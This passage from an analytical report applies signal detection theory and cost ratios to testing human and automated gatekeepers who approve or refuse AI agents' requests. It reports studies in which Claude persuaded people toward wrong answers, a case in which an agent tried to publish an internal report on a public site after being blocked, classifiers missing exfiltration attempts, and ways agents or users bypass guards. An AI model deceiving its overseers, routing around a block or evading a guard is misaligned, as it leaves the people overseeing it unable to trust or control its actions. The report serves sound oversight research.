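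Liu and colleagues don't calculate d′ or c, but their accuracy figures allow rough estimates of both. H is the share of questions on which quiz takers rejected a suggested wrong answer, and F is the share on which they rejected a suggested right answer. Quiz takers working alone received no suggestions, so the first row uses how often they would have disagreed with a wrong or a right one.

| Quiz takers | H | F | d′ | c |
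|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.1 | 0 |
| With a human persuader | 0.62 | 0.22 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| With Claude | 0.55 | 0.18 | 1.1 | 0.4 |

This looks like almost pure leniency, since persuasion made people more willing to accept whatever answer the persuader favoured, but they distinguished right from wrong answers about as well as before. The estimate is imperfect because it pools people with different response biases. Also, the reported accuracy in the truthful arm is lower than the share who chose the answer the persuader favoured, although the two should match in a two-option quiz. Using those shares instead of accuracy gives a d′ of about 1.3 for Claude and 1.4 for human persuaders, and c is still higher for Claude.

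Claude's success rate in arguing for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each quiz question, while its success rate in arguing for right ones hardly changed. Human persuaders showed no such decline. A test with only one request per gatekeeper could therefore overstate how well a deceptive model would do over a working day.

### A shift that accuracy doesn't show

A system can also shift a person's cut-off just by recommending an answer. This happened in Benk and Miller's word puzzles, although accuracy was similar in every group. The shift was largest when the recommendation came with an explanation and signs of the system's uncertainty. It was small and not statistically significant for people who could explore the evidence but saw no recommendation.

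The recommendations were right only 70% of the time. People who knew more about the task had a higher d′, but their knowledge did not predict c. Benk and Miller conclude that expertise does not protect against the shift. An organisation that chose between these systems by accuracy would see no difference, although one might lead its staff to approve requests on weaker evidence.

### How persuasive current models are

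*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that more recent models out-persuade even skilled people, based on 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal before and after a text conversation. AI models moved these ratings 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

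These experiments measured attitudes and donations, and nobody approved or refused a release request. Policy opinions also have no correct answer, so agreement can't be counted as a mistake and H and F can't be calculated. Hackenburg and colleagues show that current models can be very persuasive, but not whether persuasion would make a gatekeeper confused or lenient.

AI's persuasive advantage over human debaters seems to depend on volume. AI wrote 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to human message lengths and writing speeds, the models did no better than debaters who had trained against the AI. Matched pairs therefore need equal message speed as well as equal length, and capping both might also protect a human gatekeeper. Liu and colleagues had linked part of Claude's advantage to words of extreme confidence such as "completely",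 but adjusting for such words did not reduce the advantage in the newer experiments.

Participants' sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate, so a gatekeeper who relies on sensing dishonesty would probably do badly.

### Crossing legitimacy with persuasion

To separate the three effects, a tester needs legitimate and illegitimate requests, each in a plain and a persuasive form. In the payroll example, the manager's approval is either in force or withdrawn, and the agent either simply asks for the file's release or argues for it. The tester calculates H and F separately for the plain and persuasive requests, then compares d′ and c between the two sets.

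The rules for matched pairs apply here too, so each person should see only one of the four versions of a scenario. Adding a condition with irrelevant text as long as the argument would show whether any change in decisions comes from the argument or from having more to read.

A probit regression, which predicts z of the refusal rate, can estimate everything together:

z(refusal rate) = b₀ + b₁ × I + b₂ × P + b₃ × I × P

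Here, I is 1 for an illegitimate request and 0 for a legitimate one, and P is 1 for a persuasive presentation and 0 for a plain one. The coefficient b₁ is d′ for plain requests, and b₃ is the change in d′ that persuasion causes. The change in c is −(b₂ + b₃/2). The coefficient b₂ measures the effect of persuasion on legitimate requests only, so it doesn't by itself measure the change in the gatekeeper's lean. In the invented example of confusion, b₂ is 0.5 although c doesn't change.

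Changes in d′ are harder to detect than changes in c. With the invented figures above, independent decisions and a 5% significance level, a tester would need about 80 decisions of each of the four kinds for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in c from 0 to 0.5, and about 265 of each for the same chance of detecting a fall in d′ from 2 to 1.5. A study of moderate size can therefore easily miss a change in d′ while detecting an equal change in c. Finding no clear change in d′ is weak evidence that a gatekeeper's judgment is unharmed.

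### The nearest published experiment

Several of the studies already described have part of this design. Hossain and colleagues used legitimate and illegitimate requests, but varied the approval screen rather than the agent's argument. Yan also measured both kinds of error, but the assistant did not argue for its actions. People still approved many of the overreach actions. A tester therefore needs to include requests made without an argument to know how many wrongful releases persuasion caused.

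The customer-support experiment by Basta and colleagues comes closest to the full design. Simulated users ask the model to change an account's email address, which it may do only if the system reports valid verification. Some users apply no pressure. Others claim authority, cite a source, say that other people agree with them, or keep repeating the demand. The experiment covered seven models and 10,080 conversations.

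Five of the models never made the change without valid verification, in 960 conversations each, and acted on at least 98% of verified requests. Pressure had almost no effect on them. Ministral 3B, a small model, wrongly made the change in 58 of 672 conversations, and in 45 of those the user had claimed authority. Ministral 8B made the change without valid verification in only 1.3% of conversations, but it refused about half of the verified users. It had also failed the checks without pressure, so persuasion can't be the only cause of those refusals.

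The experiment varies both legitimacy and persuasion, but the requester is a simulated customer, not an AI system seeking more access for itself. The task is also easy, because one line from the system is enough to decide every case. For six of the models, Basta and colleagues kept only scenarios that the model had decided correctly without pressure, so these models make no errors on plain requests by construction, and persuasion could only make their results worse. A closer test would have an AI agent argue for its own release requests with evidence that takes some effort to check. It would also include plain requests that the gatekeeper sometimes gets wrong.

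## The cost of refusing a legitimate request

A gatekeeper that becomes stricter usually stops more illegitimate requests and refuses more legitimate ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. H, F, d′ and c don't measure that harm, so the tester has to supply an estimate of it.

### What each mistake costs

The most direct result of a wrongful refusal is that work doesn't get done. *AgentGuard* (2026) describes a guard for coding agents. Three reviewers examined 300 runs in which the guard was active, and in 55 of them harmless work went unfinished because the guard had intervened. Some of those interventions may have been correct, so the figure doesn't measure how often the guard was wrong.

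Delay usually does less harm. Anthropic says that when its classifier wrongly blocks an action in Claude Code, the agent normally tries again and finds another way, so the mistake adds one retry. The harm would be much greater if every block ended the session. About 55% of sessions with 200 legitimate actions under review would then end early, assuming an F of 0.004 and independent decisions. Something similar can happen when no user is present, because the system shuts the agent down after too many refusals.

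*Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents look for another path after a denial, which gives the gatekeeper a further decision to get wrong. The new path can be worse than the old one. When a technical fault stopped an agent at Anthropic from uploading a report to an internal drive, the agent tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. A wrongful refusal could have the same effect.

The least visible cost is that people stop using the gatekeeper. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files, and in 80 of them the user had let actions run without approval. Some users did this to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Suppose a gatekeeper stops 90% of the illegitimate requests it sees (an H of 0.90), but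 users bypass it in a quarter of sessions, and those sessions contain as many illegitimate requests as the others. The system then stops only 67.5% of illegitimate requests. This evidence concerns people tired of prompts rather than refusals, though a refusal interrupts them at least as much.

How serious a wrongful release is depends on how much harm it does and whether anyone can undo it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends classifying actions by these two properties before deciding which ones need approval. Anthropic combines them in a severity scale from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

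Refusals can do irreversible harm too. A security team that can't get a command approved during an attack may lose the system it is defending. Testers should therefore estimate the harms for the setting they care about, and not assume that a refusal is always the safe mistake.

### Turning costs into points

The cost ratio, R, is the cost of one wrongful release divided by the cost of one wrongful refusal. If a wrongful refusal loses one point, a wrongful release loses R points, and the average loss per request is

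q × F + (1 − q) × (1 − H) × R

The gatekeeper in the first worked example wrongly refused 8 of 80 legitimate requests and wrongly released 2 of 20 illegitimate ones. If R is 10, it loses 8 + 20 = 28 points, while a gatekeeper that refuses everything loses 80 and one that approves everything loses 200. If R is 50, the first gatekeeper loses 108 points, so refusing everything becomes the better policy because it still loses only 80.

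Raw losses are hard to compare across tests. NIST (2018), the US standards institute, faced the same problem when evaluating software that recognises speakers by voice. It divides a system's loss by the loss from always accepting or always rejecting, whichever is smaller. A score of 1 means the system does no better than one that ignores the recording. On this scale, the gatekeeper above scores 0.35 when R is 10 and 1.35 when R is 50.

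One ratio rarely suits every request in a test. A tester might use a ratio of 2 for actions that a user can easily undo and 200 for actions that destroy customer data, then calculate the loss for each group separately.

### Where the best gatekeeper sets its cut-off

Suppose the gatekeeper has read a request and thinks there is a probability p that it is illegitimate. Refusing it costs 1 − p on average, since refusal is a mistake only if the request is legitimate. Approving it costs p × R. The gatekeeper should therefore refuse when

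p × R > 1 − p

which means when p is greater than 1/(1 + R). With a ratio of 50, it should refuse anything with more than about a 2% chance of being illegitimate.

That probability depends partly on how common illegitimate requests are and partly on the request itself. The likelihood ratio, L, measures the second part. It is how often an illegitimate request would give the gatekeeper this impression, divided by how often a legitimate one would. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a request is illegitimate are L × (1 − q)/q. Putting these odds into the inequality gives the rule for the best cut-off:

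refuse when L > [q/(1 − q)]/R

In a chapter also called *Signal Detection Theory*, Landy derives the general version, which includes rewards for correct answers. In the model with two equally wide bell curves, the best criterion c is the natural logarithm of the right-hand side, divided by d′.

The table gives the results for a gatekeeper with a d′ of 1.5 and a cost ratio of 50. The last three columns show the points lost per 100 requests.

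| q | Best c | F | H | Best gatekeeper | Refuses everything | Approves everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2.6 | 97% | 99.96% | 49.4 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 0.9 | −1.1 | 65% | 97% | 73.4 | 90 | 500 |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 11% | 62% | 30.5 | 99 | 50 |

When half the requests are legitimate, the best gatekeeper refuses about 97% of them and saves only 0.6 points per 100 requests compared with refusing everything. The score on a test with this mix and these costs would therefore hardly distinguish good judgment from none, despite the many legitimate requests. The high refusal rate results from the mix and the costs, not from a fault in the gatekeeper.

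When 99% of requests are legitimate, the best gatekeeper refuses about 11% of the legitimate requests and catches about 62% of the illegitimate ones. It lets the other 38% through, even though each one adds 50 points to the loss, because with a d′ of only 1.5, stopping more of them would mean refusing so many legitimate requests that the total loss would rise. Landy describes the same conflict for airport baggage screeners. A missed bomb is disastrous, which favours searching more bags, but bombs are very rare, which favours searching fewer.

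### When judgment beats constant refusal

A gatekeeper that refuses everything makes no wrongful releases and loses q points per request. A gatekeeper with a given H and F does better if

q × F + (1 − q) × (1 − H) × R < q

Rearranging gives the largest cost ratio at which its judgment is worth having:

R < q(1 − F)/[(1 − q)(1 − H)]

The numerator is the legitimate work the gatekeeper lets through, and the denominator is the illegitimate requests it lets through with it. A similar calculation shows that it beats constant approval when R is greater than qF/[(1 − q)H]. For a gatekeeper with an H of 0.9 and an F of 0.05, the limits are:

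| q | Beats constant approval if R is above | Beats constant refusal if R is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 9.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 85.5 |
| 0.99 | 5.5 | about 940 |

Suppose a tester gives this gatekeeper 50 legitimate and 50 illegitimate requests, and deducts one point for each wrong refusal and 50 for each wrong release because that ratio seems right for the real job. On average, the gatekeeper wrongly refuses 2.5 requests and wrongly releases five, so it loses 252.5 points. A gatekeeper that refuses every request without reading it loses 50.

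Even when a test includes legitimate requests and penalises their refusal, a gatekeeper can do well by refusing everything if the penalty is too small for the mix of requests. The AI-box game is the extreme case because it has no penalty for wrongful refusal, which makes the ratio of the wrongful-release penalty to the wrongful-refusal penalty infinite.

The gatekeeper could reduce its loss to about 29 points by becoming stricter. With its d′ of about 2.9, the best cut-off for this test would raise its F from 5% to 45%. The limit of 9.5 therefore applies only at its current cut-off. Testers can calculate the limit before a test from the H and F they expect of a competent gatekeeper. If the intended ratio is above the limit, the score will reward gatekeepers for refusing nearly everything.

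### Paying participants

Human gatekeepers in a test lose nothing by refusing a legitimate request unless the tester sets a penalty. Yan told participants that there were no right or wrong answers. Anthropic paid its testers but didn't tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Such studies are useful for showing how people tend to decide when nobody has told them the consequences of a mistake, but people might decide quite differently when the stakes are real.

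Money is the simplest way to communicate a cost ratio. Hanover College's teaching page on signal detection notes that money has a fairly precise value, while people may value other outcomes differently. The tester can reward correct decisions, fine mistakes or do both, because only the difference in payoff between being right and being wrong matters in Landy's formula. For example, a tester could pay 10 cents for a correct release and nothing for a wrongful refusal, then pay 50 cents for a correct refusal and deduct $4.50 for a wrongful release. The differences are 10 cents and $5, so the ratio is 50.

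Penalizing wrongful releases much more than wrongful refusals is awkward in practice. A participant who starts with $5 and loses it all on one wrongful release has no further reason to be careful. To keep participants from running out of money partway through, the tester could instead draw one decision at random after the test and deduct $5 if it was a wrongful release or 10 cents if it was a wrongful refusal. But in a test of 100 requests, each wrongful refusal would then cost a tenth of a cent on average, which gives participants little reason to read the requests.

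A tester who wants to know how people behave when a wrongful release is 50 times as bad as a wrongful refusal probably needs a larger budget. A tester who mainly wants to measure sensitivity (d′) can avoid this by using a moderate penalty ratio, such as 5, because in theory the penalties affect the cut-off but not sensitivity.

Even with clear payments, people don't move their cut-off far enough. Landy reports that participants given unequal payoffs typically shift in the right direction but less than the theory recommends. With a d′ of 1.5, a cost ratio of 50 and an even mix, a participant who moves halfway from neutral to the best cut-off loses about 85 points per 100 requests, while one who refuses everything loses 50. A low payout may therefore reflect a poorly chosen cut-off rather than poor judgment of the requests, which is another reason to report H and F beside it.

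Payments can also help measure sensitivity. If the same people judge several blocks of requests at different cost ratios, each block gives a different pair of H and F, and together the pairs trace the ROC curve.

### A guard that escalated almost everything

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) applied a cost table to a guard for coding agents. The guard gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100, using fixed rules for clear cases and a language model for the rest. If the score is below a threshold, the action runs. Otherwise the guard escalates it to a human reviewer.

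Turan tested the guard on 125 actions, most of them deliberately difficult. Some were disguised attacks, and others only looked alarming, such as deleting a folder of downloaded packages that the user can easily download again. Each action had one of three labels, and the costs were as follows:

| Label | Number of actions | Cost if the action runs | Cost if the guard escalates it |
|---|---|---|---|
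| Safe | 42 | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 52 | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 31 | 50 | 1 |

The policy with the lowest penalty was to escalate almost every action. The guard had to escalate about 100% of the safe actions to avoid missing any dangerous ones. A stronger scoring model helped only slightly.

Turan acknowledges that the 50-to-1 ratio is a chosen value and that it drives this result, and the table shows how strongly. Escalating all 125 actions incurs a 73-point penalty. Correctly letting all 42 safe actions run would remove 42 of those points, but letting a single "should be blocked" action run would add 49. So a guard that lets even one of these 31 actions run does worse than escalating everything, however good its other decisions are.

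The mix of actions matters as much as the ratio. If the set had contained 4,200 safe actions and the same 83 others, the penalty would have been 4,231 points for escalating everything and 1,810 for letting everything run. The result seems right for a set of mostly difficult actions, but it can't be generalized to an agent's ordinary work.

Escalating an action also differs from refusing it, because a safe action still runs if the reviewer approves it. The one-point penalty for escalating a safe action therefore represents an interruption, not lost work. Turan's result supports asking a person about nearly every action in this set, not refusing them all. The result also doesn't account for reviewers' mistakes, because the table sets the penalty for escalating a dangerous action at 0 or 1 whatever the reviewer then decides.

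The labels are uncertain too, because they are one author's judgments. To see how far reviewers might disagree, Turan had a language model label the actions in three roles: cautious, pragmatic and strict about compliance. Agreement among these simulated reviewers was moderate (Fleiss' κ of 0.52). The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45, so the penalty for letting an action run depends heavily on whose labels the tester uses. Human reviewers might agree more or less than the simulated ones.

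Turan then uses a simulation to argue that too much escalation makes a system less safe, because it tires the reviewer. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a set limit of reviews, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. With a limit of 25 reviews, escalating everything let 57% of the dangerous actions through, while escalating 64% of actions let 42% through. As Turan says, this result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) ran a similar simulation of approval prompts, and its ranking of policies changed with the assumptions about fatigue.

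There is some evidence that human reviewers get worse as a session goes on. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. But they started far below the perfect reviewer in Turan's model, so the model's exact numbers shouldn't be applied to people. If the decline is real, an unnecessary escalation both interrupts the reviewer and makes them less likely to catch the next dangerous action, so a penalty of one point per false alarm may be too small.

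### If a release would be catastrophic, why not refuse everything?

Some releases might be so harmful that no amount of useful work could make up for them. An overseer might then argue that constant refusal is the right policy and that a test shouldn't penalise it. The formula supports the first of these two claims, because unless H is exactly 1, a high enough cost ratio makes constant refusal better than judging each request.

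But as the forum commenter said of the AI-box game, a permanent refusal doesn't need a gatekeeper. The organisation should instead remove the agent's ability to take the action. A gatekeeper who can say yes only adds the risk that they will do so because they are persuaded, tired or careless. Some systems already work partly this way. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* describes a design in which fixed rules block certain actions before any person sees them. Anthropic has designed its classifier never to approve sending a user's code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this has to leave the automatic mode or run the command personally.

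A defender of constant refusal can answer that a channel is often hard to close because it may carry essential work as well as dangerous requests. For example, blocking code uploads would prevent leaks to a public store, but it would also stop routine uploads to the team's private one. Full isolation also takes a lot of work to maintain. According to Anthropic, each new capability needs its own configuration, and anything that requires network access breaks the isolation.

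A ban on one category also requires a way to recognise that category. In tests Anthropic published in March 2026, its classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. A rule also works only if the agent can't bypass it. The guard Turan built, for example, relies on the agent being set up to consult it. In Turan's view, any agent with direct access to files, networks or deployment tools can bypass the guard.

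These are good reasons to keep a gatekeeper, but they undermine the case for constant refusal. If an organisation keeps a channel open because it carries essential work, some requests are legitimate and refusing them does harm. A wrongful release may be 1,000 or 100,000 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, but the ratio isn't infinite, and the test should use it. The tester can also infer a ratio from an organisation's reliance on an existing gatekeeper. If the gatekeeper has an H of 0.9 and an F of 0.05, and 99% of requests are legitimate, the organisation is acting as if a wrongful release were less than about 940 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. If its managers think the true figure is far higher, they need a better gatekeeper or a closed channel.

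The objection does hold for a temporary policy. An organisation might refuse all requests for a month while it works out how to check them, and keep the channel for later use. A test during that month should measure whether the gatekeeper follows the instruction to refuse, because it does not yet have to judge requests.

### One cost ratio or a range

A single cost ratio gives one score and one ranking, which a tester needs to pay participants or choose a product. But that ratio may not suit everyone who uses the results. The same gatekeeper could release a hobbyist's coding agent and a bank's payment agent, with very different consequences.

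Medicine has the same difficulty with diagnostic tests, because doctors and patients disagree about how bad an unnecessary procedure is. *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers and Elkin, 2006) introduced a method that reports results over a range of preferences, each expressed as a threshold probability, the lowest risk of disease at which someone would want treatment. For a gatekeeper, the threshold is the probability of illegitimacy above which it should refuse, or 1/(1 + R). A threshold of 10% corresponds to a ratio of 9, and 2% to 49.

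At each threshold, the tester calculates the net benefit. In the notation used here, it is

net benefit = (1 − q) × H − q × F/R

Net benefit is the share of requests that the gatekeeper correctly refuses, minus the share it wrongly refuses weighted by the cost ratio. It ranks gatekeepers in the same order as the average loss. The net benefit curve also includes the policies of refusing every request and approving every request, so readers can see where a gatekeeper does better than both.

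Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give the invented example of a model that predicts which men need a prostate biopsy. Using the model is better than giving every man a biopsy unless the threshold probability for biopsy is below 2% or 3%. A threshold that low means treating a missed serious cancer as more than roughly 30 to 50 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, and patients this worried do best to have the biopsy without consulting the model. Similarly, in a test of gatekeepers, refusing every request is the best policy for people who consider a wrongful release sufficiently worse than a wrongful refusal, and the decision curve shows how much worse it must be.

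The table shows the points Anthropic's classifier would lose per 1,000 requests under the same approach, given its published error rates and the illustrative assumption that 99% of requests are legitimate.

| Cost ratio | Both stages | First stage only | Refuses everything | Approves everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 91 | 990 | 100 |
| 50 | 89 | 117 | 990 | 500 |
| 100 | 174 | 150 | 990 | 1,000 |
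| 500 | 854 | 414 | 990 | 5,000 |
| 2,000 | 3,404 | 1,404 | 990 | 20,000 |

The two-stage classifier does the least total harm when a wrongful release is up to about 77 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. Between that ratio and about 1,370, the strict first stage does less harm on its own, and above 1,370, refusing every request does the least. A tester who published only the result for a ratio of 50 would recommend the two-stage classifier to everyone, including people for whom the ratio is 500.

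Test designers choose the proportion of illegitimate requests, so q in these formulas has to come from actual use. *Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) adapts the method to medical studies where researchers also decide how many sick and healthy people to include.

Someone still has to choose the ends of the range. Vickers and colleagues suggest asking doctors how many biopsies they would do to find one serious cancer. An organisation could similarly be asked how many wrongful refusals it would accept to prevent one wrongful release. Both the people who lose work to refusals and the people responsible for security should answer, since they are likely to give different numbers. The tester should fix the range before seeing any results, because it is easy to pick one afterwards that makes a favoured gatekeeper look better.

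Some evaluators average over the range to get a single score. NIST averages the cost at several settings announced in advance, and *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, a paper on screening for opioid misuse, adds up net benefit across thresholds from 5% to 50%. A single score makes ranking easy, but it hides the points where one gatekeeper starts to outperform another. A range of 5% to 50% would also be a poor choice for most gatekeepers, since it covers only cost ratios from 1 to 19.

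The points where the curves cross can be quite uncertain. Vickers and colleagues think people should generally choose the option with the highest expected benefit, even if the difference isn't statistically significant, and use confidence intervals to decide whether they need more research. More research is probably needed for the Claude Code classifier, because its two versions differ on only about five of the 52 overeager actions. If they had differed on three, the two-stage version would have remained the better choice up to a ratio of about 140.

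## Setting the share of legitimate requests

In the formulas for average loss, q is the share of legitimate requests in actual use. The share in a test is usually different, and the people taking the test may assume a third value. The share of legitimate requests affects how many of a gatekeeper's refusals and approvals are right, and it can also change how a human gatekeeper decides.

### Four base rates

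One test can involve four base rates: the share of legitimate requests in real use, the share in the test, the share the tester announces, and the share gatekeepers infer from feedback and experience.

Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 requests a month and 9,900 are legitimate, so q is 0.99 in real use. A tester wants plenty of illegitimate requests and sets q to 0.50 in the test. The tester tells the gatekeepers to expect one illegitimate request in ten, a q of 0.90, because that sounds realistic. In the practice round, the tester corrects only wrongful releases. Every correction then concerns an illegitimate request, so the gatekeepers may come to expect far more than one in ten. The q they actually expect is unknown.

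In ordinary work, a gatekeeper can instead overestimate the share of legitimate requests. Users complain soon after a wrongful refusal, but a wrongful release may go unnoticed for months. A gatekeeper who learns only from complaints will probably conclude that nearly every request is legitimate.

Telling people what share of requests is legitimate doesn't guarantee that they will act on it. According to *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue*, expectations formed from experience affect a search differently than those set by instructions.

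Much of the evidence comes from studies of visual search, which report the "prevalence" of targets such as weapons or tumours. If the target is an illegitimate request, prevalence is 1 − q, so a prevalence of 1% means q = 0.99.

### The same gatekeeper under different mixes

Take a gatekeeper with an H of 0.9 and an F of 0.05, and suppose that neither rate changes with the mix. Two shares describe how far others can rely on its decisions:

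share of refusals that are justified = (1 − q)H / [(1 − q)H + qF]

share of releases that are wrongful = (1 − q)(1 − H) / [(1 − q)(1 − H) + q(1 − F)]

| q | Refusals that are justified | Releases that are wrongful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95% | 9.5% |
| 0.9 | 67% | 1.2% |
| 0.99 | 15% | 0.1% |
| 0.999 | 2% | 0.01% |

With 10,000 requests and a q of 0.99, the gatekeeper refuses 90 of the 100 illegitimate requests and 495 of the 9,900 legitimate ones, so only 90 of its 585 refusals are justified. A tester who used an even mix could correctly report that 95% of refusals in the test were justified, but users would find about five in six refusals mistaken and might start to bypass the gatekeeper. Only about 0.1% of the gatekeeper's releases are wrongful, but this is partly because illegitimate requests are rare. If it approved everything, the figure would still be only 1%.

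Testers should therefore carry over H and F from the test and recalculate these shares with the q of the intended setting. For example, with the H of 0.83 and F of 0.004 that Anthropic published for its Claude Code classifier, about 68% of blocks would be justified at a q of 0.99, and about 17% at 0.999. This method works well if the gatekeeper judges each request independently of the others. In Anthropic's later test with paid testers, the classifier's block rate stayed flat however long the session had run. A model that can see its own earlier decisions might behave differently. Testers can check this by giving it the same request after different histories.

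The same arithmetic applies in research on lie detection. Levine calls people's tendency to presume that others are honest "truth-bias", and measures it as the share of all messages that someone judges to be honest. In Levine's research, that share is always above half. As a result, people judge truths much more accurately than lies, and their overall accuracy rises linearly with the share of truths. Levine, Park and McCornack (1999) documented this pattern and called it the "veracity effect".

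*Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006), a review covering 24,483 judges, found that people correctly classified 61% of truths and 47% of lies. At those rates, they would be right 54% of the time on an even mix and 61% of the time if 99% of messages were true, though they would be no better at spotting lies. If error rates stay fixed, overall accuracy rises in a straight line with the share of true messages, so the veracity effect doesn't require people to judge differently when the mix changes.

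### Why an approval rate is not a base rate

Developers publish approval rates but not q, the share of requests that are legitimate. Published rates include 97% for permission prompts in Claude Code (93% in an earlier post from Anthropic) and 99% for OpenAI's Auto-review. These rates don't measure q, because they include illegitimate requests that were wrongly approved and leave out legitimate ones that were wrongly refused.

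If r is the share of requests refused, rearranging the earlier formula for r gives

1 − q = (r − F)/(H − F)

Suppose Claude Code's users catch dangerous commands as rarely as Anthropic's paid testers did, with an H of 0.136. A refusal rate of 3% would then imply that 22% of prompts were illegitimate if F were 0, 16% if F were 0.01, and none if F were 0.03. Because F is unpublished, we can't tell from the refusal rate which estimate is right. Similarly, the rise from 93% to 97% could mean that agents had started asking for safer things or that users had stopped reading the prompts.

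A developer can misread denials in the same way. Anthropic reports that the classifier denies at least one action in about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, and treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But with an F of 0.004, a session with 26 legitimate actions has a 10% chance of at least one wrongful block. False alarms alone could explain the figure if sessions are about that long.

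The actions that trigger permission prompts are also a selected group. About half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version have written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Such rules change the mix of requests that people see, so the relevant q is the share of legitimate requests among those that reach the gatekeeper.

The direct way to estimate q is to draw a random sample of those requests and have independent labellers apply the stated standard. If they find 10 illegitimate requests in 1,000, the estimate is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5% to 1.8%. For the gatekeeper in the table, the share of justified refusals would then be between 8% and 25%, which is still imprecise but far better than a guess based on approvals.

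### People miss more of what is rare

Human gatekeepers' H and F probably change with the mix. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, reported that people searching images perform much worse when targets are rare, which researchers call the prevalence effect. According to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%. In the terms used here, H fell from 0.93 to 0.70.

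False alarms usually fall along with hits as prevalence drops. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, when prevalence fell from 50% to 10%, hits fell from 58% to 40% and false alarms from 2% to 0.4%. By the earlier formulas, d′ hardly changed (2.3 and 2.4), while c rose from 0.9 to about 1.5.

This is the usual pattern. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. The criterion differed between low and medium prevalence by 1.8 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1), while sensitivity did not differ significantly. Expertise made no significant difference. The true shift is probably smaller than 1.8, because the largest effects came from small studies and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

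The shift was larger when people received feedback after every decision. When targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that nothing was there, so people learn to expect nothing. Without feedback, the shift can disappear. In some classification tasks that Caruso and colleagues discuss, people who received no feedback even put more borderline items into the rare category. A gatekeeper who rarely sees an illegitimate request and never learns the outcome might therefore become stricter about unusual but harmless requests. The direction of the shift in gatekeepers needs to be measured.

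The best cut-off moves towards approval as illegitimate requests become rarer, so a shift in that direction isn't necessarily a fault. But people may move their cut-off further than the consequences of each kind of error justify, or they may have stopped paying attention. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* argues for inattention. If the gatekeeper with an H of 0.9 and an F of 0.05 approves 30% of requests without reading them, H falls to 0.63 and F to 0.035. This raises c from 0.2 to 0.7, but it also lowers d′ from 2.9 to 2.1. The combined studies show no consistent fall in d′, so lapses like these are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

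The effect also appears in professional work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the prevalence of cancer in their work only from about 0.3% to 1%. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. They wrongly flagged 20% of the normal cases in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance.

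These rates give a d′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, so the cut-off may not be the only thing that changed. The clinic also differed from the laboratory in other ways, and pooling the results of 14 readers can lower d′ by itself. Even so, anyone who had tested these radiologists only with an even mix would have expected fewer than half the misses that occurred in the clinic.

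Prevalence can matter separately for each kind of target. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the 30 items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Even if half the requests in a test are illegitimate, H could therefore be low for one unusual kind of theft because gatekeepers see it only once in hundreds of requests.

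### When feedback and reality have different mixes

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to separating the four base rates. Participants classified images of white blood cells as "blast" (cancerous) or "non-blast". The results are indirect evidence about gatekeepers, because nobody argued for a particular answer and nothing was released.

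The first part reanalyses two experiments with 96 undergraduates. The experimenters announced the share of blasts before each block of images and gave no feedback during the main task. When 10% of the images were blasts, individuals missed 51.1% of the blasts on average. Epping and colleagues formed crowds by drawing up to seven judgments of an image at random and taking the majority answer. At 10% prevalence, the miss rate rose as the crowd grew from one judgment to seven.

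A majority vote helps only if the individual voters are usually right. If each of three independent voters is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

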